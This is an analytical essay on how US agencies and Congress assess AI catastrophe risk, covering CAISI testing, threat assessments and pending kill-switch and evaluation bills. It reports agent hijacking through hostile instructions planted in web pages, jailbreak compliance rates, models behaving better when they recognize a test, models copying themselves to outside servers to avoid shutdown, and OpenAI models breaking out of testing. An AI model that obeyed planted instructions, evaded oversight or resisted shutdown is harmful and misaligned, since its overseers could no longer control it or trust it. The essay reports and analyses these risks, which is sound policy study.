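CAISI, the testing center inside NIST, checks models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. Specialists from several agencies work on this together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security group, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, as ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports. The government did not disclose the terms or what it would do if a model's results were alarming.

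In a typical cyber test, evaluators give a model a vulnerable computer system and count how many of its weaknesses the model exploits. For biology and chemistry, they can ask questions that a trained scientist could answer, such as why a laboratory procedure failed. To test agent behavior, they let the model carry out a task by itself with tools such as a browser or an email account. To test for what researchers call agent hijacking, they may hide a hostile instruction in a web page that the agent will read, then record whether the agent obeys it.

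In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the evaluators used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

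The 94% is the share of CAISI's own test requests that the model answered, not a probability of harm. An analyst needs several more numbers to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups a year want to build a biological weapon and half of them turn to a certain model. The model answers 90% of the time, its help enables one group in a hundred to succeed, and one successful attack in a hundred spreads worldwide. The chance of a global catastrophe is then about 1 in 2,200 a year (10 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01).

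If the model's help instead led one group in ten to succeed, the answer would be about 1 in 220. Tests like CAISI's measure only the model's compliance rate, the 0.9, and the other figures are mostly guesswork. The tests are still useful because, in this example, cutting compliance from 90% to 8% would reduce the risk more than tenfold, as long as the groups couldn't switch to another model.

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. In January 2025, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, its staff published results of attempts to hijack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which the testers had developed against this model, worked 81% of the time. The 11% therefore mostly reflected the weakness of the older attacks. A low score on a safety test can't rule out that a more determined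 attacker would do better.

NIST's paper AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyze results, which at least makes clear what wider set of tasks a score represents. But even with a perfect estimate of an AI model's score, we still wouldn't know how many people would attempt an attack.

Hijacking tests also cover only one kind of loss of control, in which an outsider takes over the agent. An agent that resists every planted instruction could still pursue its own aims against its operator's wishes. Testers can look for this by giving a model a chance to deceive them or avoid a shutdown, but a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in actual use.

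### Months behind the frontier

In two 2026 evaluations, CAISI reported its main results by comparing the models it tested with earlier American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, on a measure CAISI built from a suite of benchmarks. The model did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

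The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months before GLM-5.2, and its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months before. The evaluators described its safeguards and security as mixed, and thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

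Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it where its developer can't monitor it, and remove its safeguards. The gaps therefore show roughly how much warning the government has between a dangerous ability appearing in a commercial model that its developer can monitor and becoming available to anyone with enough computers. In cyber, the gap seems to be about four months, which is a short time to repair a country's hospital networks. Officials can use this figure to plan without knowing the probability of an attack. But it could mislead them if they assumed a wide gap meant safety, because an American frontier model can also cause a catastrophe.

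These evaluations are CAISI's own work, so they count as official positions, but only on what the models could do when tested. The evaluations it has published since 2025 mostly concern Chinese models. Much less is public about what testers find in American models before release, and the National Security Agency's tests are secret.

### The annual threat assessments

The intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* is the federal document where readers would most expect a judgment about likelihood. The National Intelligence Council prepares it each year with all the agencies, and the analysts routinely use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to indicate set ranges of probability.

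ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (March 2025) describes AI as a tool of rival states. The analysts thought China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They expected the Chinese military to use language models to produce fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks, and they reported that Russia was making deepfakes. They used the word "catastrophic" only for the damage that Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons could do. The assessment does not mention loss of control over AI or human extinction.

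AI had its own section a year later. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI a major subtheme of the new edition and noted that the agencies had left out disinformation. Most of the section is about economic advantage, computer chips and the race with China. But the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) also wrote that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". A later passage on military and intelligence uses calls for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before agencies and armed forces deploy such systems widely.

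Those two remarks are as close as either edition comes to discussing loss of control. Both are advice, and neither describes how people might lose control, how likely that is or what would follow. The second comes after examples such as choosing targets, steering uncrewed vehicles and sorting intelligence data, so the analysts probably had systems like these in mind rather than a superintelligence that escapes its developer. The 2026 edition doesn't mention extinction either. It uses "existential threat" once, for the possibility that Russia's war in Ukraine expands into such a threat to the American homeland.

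The edition also warned of new biological threats, which the analysts attributed to advances in bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and gene editing, again without mentioning AI. CAISI, however, tests AI models for whether they can help with biological weapons.

Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then the director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 edition to senators on 18 March as "the Intelligence Community's assessment", which makes it an official position in the strict sense. It concentrates on direct, serious threats "primarily during the next year", so a contributor who feared a disaster in 2030 could have left it out. The edition therefore doesn't show that the agencies officially consider extinction by AI impossible.

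The one-year focus can't be the whole explanation, since the same assessment projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Intelligence agencies can photograph missile factories and intercept officials' conversations. But loss of control over AI may involve no foreign adversary to spy on, and much of the relevant evidence is inside American companies, where these agencies do not usually collect intelligence.

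### Homeland Security and the Energy Department

Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote about likelihood in its 2024 report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, which Biden's order had required. The office finished the report in April, but it became public only in June, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

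The office warned that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making attackers better at planning and carrying out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team*, 2024). It also wrote that gaps in American biological and chemical security rules, together with wider use of AI, "could increase the likelihood" of dangerous research results, intended or not (quoted in Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*, 2024).

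That sentence describes a rise in likelihood but gives no starting point or amount. A rise from one in a million to two in a million would fit it, as would one from 1% to 10%. The word "could" also leaves open that the likelihood won't rise at all. But the sentence does cover accidents, such as a researcher who follows an AI tool's suggestion and unintentionally makes a pathogen more dangerous.

The warning is clearer about how AI could increase the threat than about how much. In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Nover interviewed the office's head, Mary Ellen Callahan, who said AI lowers the barriers to entry. Access to a laboratory remains an obstacle, since a person with perfect instructions still has to make the agent. The office noted that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, might let someone develop parts of a weapon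 without attracting attention.

The order asked the office about weapons that people make with AI's help. It did not ask about AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, which the RAND researchers considered later.

Biden's order also required federal agencies to assess how AI could endanger the country's critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the results in December 2024. All the assessments identified ways the industries used AI, but most did not fully identify the risks, including how likely they were. None measured risk by combining the probability of an event with the harm it would do. The auditors partly blamed Homeland Security's guidance, which had not fully explained how to do this. The assessments concerned failures and attacks much smaller than a global catastrophe, and the agencies had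 far more experience with these.

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether the company's models reveal dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. It is meant to let students learn how a reactor works without helping someone build a bomb. In early tests the classifier was right 96% of the time.

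Like CAISI's 94%, this figure is a rate on test cases. It measures how well one safeguard works but not how many people are trying to get past it. Someone who had learned enough physics elsewhere would not need the model.

The department also published a study of AI in the energy system in April 2024. The study sorts the risks into four groups: unintended failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, hostile uses of AI, and tampering with the software supply chain. It counts misalignment among the unintended failures. In a power grid, a misaligned program could meet its operators' target in a way they never wanted, such as holding down costs by running equipment too close to its limits. This is a local form of a problem that also worries researchers at the scale of civilization. The study describes how such failures could happen, which engineers need to know before anyone can estimate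 how often they will.

### Emil Michael and the "doom loop"

On 10 September 2026, the day Trump told reporters that he had no concerns, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering, also dismissed the extinction warnings. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and written that people in the industry believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) carries the Bloomberg report by Courtney McBride.

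Michael told a defense industry conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about destroying humanity or putting 40% of Americans out of work. He put this down to fear of data centers and change, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". Newspapers that attribute the dismissal to "Pentagon officials" seem to be relying on his remarks alone.

Michael may be right about why the post had drawn more than 150 million views by then, but why people share a warning has little to do with whether it is true. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and senior colleagues publicly backed him, so fear of data centers can hardly explain their view. Michael also said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could reduce the potential harms. The Bloomberg report mentions no Pentagon study supporting either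 point.

He was not a neutral observer of Anthropic, because early in 2026 he helped lead the department's negotiations with the company over military use of its Claude models. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contract terms and built-in safeguards ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Amodei argued that frontier systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

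The talks failed, and the department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The company sued in California and Washington, D.C. By the time of Michael's speech, the California judge had ruled for Anthropic and the appeals court in Washington had not yet ruled. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company and would move the rest by the end of September. He still wanted software the military could use "in an unconstrained way", according to Claims Journal.

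The department and Anthropic disagreed about whether today's models are dependable enough to choose targets without a person, a more immediate question than extinction. The intelligence agencies' advice in March about reducing the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment fits Anthropic's side of that argument better than the Pentagon's. The dispute doesn't prove Michael wrong about extinction, just as Anthropic's interest in being seen as the careful company doesn't prove its researchers wrong.

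Earlier in 2026, Michael said he was concerned about companies releasing what he called "cyber weapons", and gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, according to C4ISRNET's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. An official who waits for a demonstration will always find the cyber threat more convincing than extinction, because testers can show that a model breaks into computers but nobody can demonstrate extinction in advance.

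Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, reached the opposite conclusion the same week as Michael's speech. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he wrote that if AI's abilities advanced fast enough, people could permanently lose control of it "in the very near term", and that most people could die. He called the risk "meaningful". His experience with the federal testing program gives his opinion some weight, but he had left the government and was giving his own view.

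## What Congress has said, asked for and left undone

Members of Congress have talked about extinction by AI more openly than any federal agency has, and in September 2026 dozens of them demanded action within a few days. Congress as an institution has said far less, because it takes a position only when both houses agree on a text. The only law in which it has addressed existential risk, the GCRMA, doesn't mention AI by name.

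### What commits Congress and what doesn't

On 25 February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI and robotics had put the country at the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history". His speech appears in the *Congressional Record*, but this official transcript of debates includes almost anything a senator says on the floor, so the opinion is Sanders's own.

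The same goes for testimony in a hearing record. When a committee sends a bill to the full chamber, it usually writes a report explaining why, and that report gives the committee's view. Either chamber can also adopt a resolution, which expresses only that chamber's view.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, begins with the words "It is the sense of Congress". Congress has never voted on the bill, so the statement represents only the sponsors' view. It would represent the view of Congress if both houses passed the bill, but it still wouldn't require anyone to do anything.

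In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, brought about 80 people to the Capitol, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The event was a private discussion under rules that kept speakers anonymous, not a congressional proceeding, and it bound no one. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants thought forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive had a poor record. Some warned against basing policy on any single estimate, though most agreed that the uncertainty was itself a reason to plan early.

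### The 2023 hearings and the "doomsday" forum

Extinction barely came up in the Senate's best-known hearing on AI. On 16 May 2023 Blumenthal, who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. After another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

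The same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on 25 July. Amodei said that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack, and called the risk substantial. In May 2025, within that period, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. This supports Amodei's forecast but does not confirm it.

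Bengio told the senators that human-level AI might be a few years or a couple of decades away. Russell asked for a kill switch that must activate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. None of the three gave a probability of extinction in his opening statement. The hearings did have some effect, since Blumenthal and Hawley, the panel's senior Republican, later wrote the 2025 bill together.

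Later in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organized nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. The eighth, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio, Russell and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic attended. So did skeptics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who has complained that accounts of how AI would kill everyone are too vague.

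Given the forum's title, someone may well have asked the participants for their P(doom), but the Senate published no transcript, so the official record doesn't show whether anyone did. Any numbers would have been the participants' own, because the forum had no power to adopt findings.

### Three documents from 2024

Schumer and fellow senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. In one passage, they came close to asking for a risk estimate by encouraging Senate committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, and then characterize "the likelihood of AGI development" and "the magnitude of the risks".

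The likelihood in that passage is the chance that somebody builds AGI. The senators asked for the size of the risks but not their probability, so a committee could have followed the advice fully without asking how likely AGI was to cause a disaster once it existed. No committee appears to have published even what the senators did request.

A month earlier, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had sent the senators who wrote the roadmap a framework for "extreme" AI risks, meaning biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear ones. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and required developers to notify the government while building such a model and get a license before releasing it. The four justified this by what a model might be able to do, and did not estimate how often anyone would use it to do harm. They and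 Senator Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, but it lapsed weeks later when that Congress ended.

The House's bipartisan task force on AI also reported in December 2024. Its 24 members made 89 recommendations on subjects from farming to copyright, and generally preferred to regulate AI separately in each industry. They did not estimate the likelihood of a global catastrophe. The co-chairs, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, each sponsored a bill on catastrophic harm in July 2026.

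### The offices that advise Congress

Congress's own staff agencies have not published an estimate of the risk. The Congressional Research Service has written about how the government might keep control of advanced AI, but it has not published a probability that people will lose control.

In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office examined the human effects of generative AI, including unsafe systems and cyberattacks. It said that firm statements about the risks were hard to make because the technology changes quickly and developers keep important technical details private. It gave no figure for the risk of extinction, which would be even harder to estimate for the same reasons.

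The Congressional Budget Office published a paper in December 2024 on how AI could affect the economy and the federal budget. It covered growth, employment, taxes and spending, but not human extinction. When the office estimates what an AI bill would cost the Treasury, it doesn't account for the danger the bill is meant to reduce.

### Reading the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for a number

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. Companies with models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

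The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* uses the word "likelihood" once, in section 5(b)(1). That clause would require the program to offer testing to "systematically collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents" for a given system. The bill counts loss of control as an adverse incident, so the department would have to gather evidence on how likely it is. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, summarizes this as testing systems "for likelihood of incidents".

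The clause may not lead to an official estimate, because it calls for collecting data on a likelihood without calling for anyone to state one. It also covers only one system at a time, and the tests would be classified.

A larger difficulty is the breadth of the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which has seven alternatives. They include a serious failure, an AI system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", but also any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that gives medical advice against its operator's instructions meets the second description.

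Suppose testers find that a model breaks some rule in one session out of a thousand. The likelihood of a "loss-of-control scenario" is then 0.1% per session. If the public uses the model a million times a day, about a thousand such scenarios will occur every day, perhaps without hurting anyone. The 0.1% figure could therefore be accurate but useless for judging the chance of a takeover.

Two other clauses deal with existential danger. Section 5(b)(7) would have the program help Congress determine "the potential" for AI systems to escape human control or pose "existential threats to humanity". Section 5(c)(2)(F) would require the Energy Secretary to include evaluations of the same potential in a plan sent to Congress within 360 days and updated every year. Neither clause requires a number, so a Secretary could comply with both by describing the potential as low, serious or growing. The bill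 doesn't define "existential", although it could have used the GCRMA's definition.

Section 5(b)(8) has the department prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalization, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". The sponsors did not specify what counts as likely, so someone would have to judge that before the government took over an industry.

The bill is an incomplete route to a federal estimate, but it goes further than anything the agencies now do in public. It would require yearly evaluations of existential risk, based on tests that companies could not refuse. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

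The bill has moved slowly. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported in March that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had become a cosponsor. According to the blog, her support might be enough for the committee to consider the bill, but opposition from the AI industry might still stop it.

### "Probability and magnitude" in the FRONTIER Act

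The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, uses probability more directly. Under the bill, a frontier model's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the "probability and magnitude" of both.

The outcome can depend on the probability assigned to a disaster. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails.

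Private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would make this judgment for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The department could appoint expert panels on particular risks to advise it about the licenses. The definition doesn't require a numerical probability, so an assessor could assess the probability in words.

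The bill also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the U.S. Code does. Its definition covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be crimes, or evaded control. A cyberattack that derailed one crowded train could qualify. If the bill became law, assessors might produce many estimates of "catastrophic risk" that readers could mistake for estimates of the risk that civilization ends.

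### September 2026

Jacob Coxon posted his warning on Tuesday 8 September. He had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Evan Hubinger backed him with a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

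Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI the next day. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up and take this seriously", and Ted Cruz, on the talk show *The View*, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", as BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports. By Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

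They were reacting to events as well as to what people inside one company believed. Since July, researchers had been working out how OpenAI's models had broken out of testing and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sanders arranged a private, hour-long briefing on 16 September for senators of both parties, with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the breach. Because it was private, the briefing leaves even less of an official record than a hearing would. Nobody from the big AI companies was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

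Members had no shortage of bills to choose from.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Where it stood on 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Make the largest models undergo federal testing | No floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require published safety plans and outside audits; override state laws on AI development for three years | No floor vote |
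| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Make developers able to slow or stop a model; let Homeland Security order them to | No floor vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Paul objected on 16 September |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | Impose AI safety measures | Cruz objected on 29 September |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Forbid superintelligence permanently; create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Announced on 23 September |
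| Unnamed draft | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Sponsors had released no text | Talks at a standstill |

The unnamed draft had the best-placed sponsors, because John Thune was the majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, so they could get a bill through committee and onto the floor. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. On 15 September, Thune told reporters he thought the bill was the "right approach" but wondered "if it gets any traction". The draft built on an AI bill that he and Amy Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

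By 29 September, 19 days after a bill had seemed imminent, the talks had stopped. Cruz said the two sides had no agreement, so a committee session on the bill would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Congress failed to act partly because it had little time. The House had four working days left before the election when the warnings came, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the vote as essentially gone by 16 September. Members also disagreed about what to do. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test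 as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties. Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a day after the President called the danger a hoax.

### One objection is enough

On 16 September, John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. His objection alone blocked the request, and nobody knows how the other 98 senators would have voted, though headlines said the Senate had blocked a kill switch.

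Kennedy argued that a model able to improve itself might, at worst, get beyond human control. Paul replied that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

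This is a good objection to a loosely worded bill, but more precise wording can meet it, such as a computing threshold like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned it down because another study would mean more delay. He may have been right about the delay, but the committee could have asked for the estimate Congress still lacks.

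Mark Warner of Virginia used the same procedure for his own bill on 29 September, within a few hours of the signing of the White House Accord. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz was still hoping to write a bill with Klobuchar, which may be why he objected. An earlier Warner bill, from July, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provided for testing before release. Its definition of covered models was very close to the one in Biden's revoked order.

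Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to use the kill switch to the company, whereas the House bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had already had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. President Trump insists that he already has "tremendous" power over the companies. The export episode partly supports him, but it also suggests that the government was improvising.

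Neither kind of switch would work on every copy of a model. A developer can turn off its own servers, but not stolen copies or copies the model has hidden elsewhere. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, mentions tests in which models tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. Those tests are a reason both to require a switch and to avoid relying on it too much.

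A bill from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban makes most sense if the danger is large and testing can't reduce it much. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million would probably find it absurd to give up the medicines and growth, while someone who accepted Hubinger's figure might think the sacrifice small. The case for the other bills depends less on the probability of extinction, because testing a model or being able to turn it off is useful against hackers too.

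### The skeptics

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the industry's fears of extinction were overstated. He argued that companies could police themselves and slow down if they wished, and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. But some executives wanted a common rule because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Johnson also said that he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House, and the Accord followed two weeks later.

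Some Democrats had doubts too. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." In this member's experience, people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their credibility. Dismissing such predictions is sensible for someone who hears many of them, but it would also mean dismissing the rare correct one. The member backed a select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me".

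Other members accepted the danger but wanted a lighter response. Nathaniel Moran supported a kill switch, but he also wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. His AI Incident Reporting Act from June would have a federal department use "capability or other thresholds" to decide which models could pose significant risks. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was about to retire, rejected Trump's word "hoax". He wanted the companies to work out their own rules first, and Congress could then write some of them into law.

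None of the skeptics gave a probability either, and none cited a federal assessment showing the risk to be small. Both sides based their arguments on company researchers' statements, recent hacking incidents and their own sense of whom to believe.

### After the election

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed the leadership for a vote in mid-September, but they did not get one. Any bill that has not passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

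They will do so in a different Congress, because Democrats won both houses in November by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the news site Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, who wants independent testing, is in line to replace him. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

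A select committee faces fewer obstacles because the House can create one by a simple majority, without the Senate or the President. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan one in September, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to his party's leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had not yet decided whether to set one up if his party won. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work from existing committees, but most of the people Solender spoke to thought it had wide support and a decent chance of happening.

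Such a committee might not be able to send bills to the floor, since the House often denies select committees that power. It could hold public hearings and, if the House allowed, issue subpoenas. It could also ask the Secretary of Homeland Security for the expert estimates of existential risk that Congress ordered in 2022.

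## The 2022 law that asks for an estimate, and the report that gave none for AI

If a select committee asked for those estimates, it would be asking for something federal law already requires. That law, the GCRMA, began as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), dated 23 June 2022. It became law on 23 December 2022.

Section 822 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with senior officials from across the government. The official text, *Title 6—Domestic Security*, lists the participants in 16 entries, from the national security adviser to the Secretary of Transportation. Some were presumably included for one hazard, such as NASA for asteroids and the US Geological Survey for volcanoes.

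No official on the list has a role specific to AI. The closest is the Commerce Department's under secretary for standards and technology, who runs NIST and so oversees CAISI, which didn't exist in 2022. The list also leaves out the director of national intelligence, who now helps lead the White House's AI task force. However, the Secretary and FEMA may bring in anyone else they think appropriate.

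Section 823 requires the Secretary to send a detailed report to the Armed Services committees of both houses, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House's transportation committee. The Senate Commerce Committee, where senators have negotiated much of their AI legislation, is not one of them. The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years after that.

Section 824 of the GCRMA also requires the Secretary to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how agencies work together in an emergency. Each annex must contain a strategy for keeping civilians safe and supplied after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that much of the country's infrastructure is out of action, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise can't help much.

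FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress again within a year of the exercise, according to the notes printed with section 824 in *Title 6—Domestic Security*. But section 824 sets no deadline for the annex itself, so if it is never added, the exercise and the follow-up report never fall due.

Section 825 gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate this work. The GCRMA therefore doesn't help the department get test results from an AI company that wants to keep them private.

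### A clause with an exception and a clause without one

Section 823(b) lists what the report to Congress must include. Paragraph (1) requires "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk" over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. Paragraph (2) requires an analysis of the most worrying individual threats. It requires estimates of the likelihood and consequences of each threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

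The exception appears only in paragraph (2). When Congress puts a qualifier in one clause but not in a neighboring one, courts usually presume that the difference is intentional. On that reading, the Secretary may omit a figure for AI after concluding that no credible one exists, but must still give the total.

Paragraph (5) suggests that "cumulative" risk means the risk from all the threats together, because it refers to limits on the Secretary's ability to assess risk "both cumulatively and for particular threats". The word could also mean only that the risk adds up over 30 years. On the wider reading, the total has to include AI if AI is one of the "emerging technologies" in the statute.

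An expert can sometimes estimate a total risk without dividing it up, which may be a reason to demand the total while excusing its parts. For example, an expert asked for the chance that some disaster kills a tenth of humanity by 2053 wouldn't have to decide whether a virus designed with AI belongs under AI or under pandemics. It is unclear whether Congress had this in mind.

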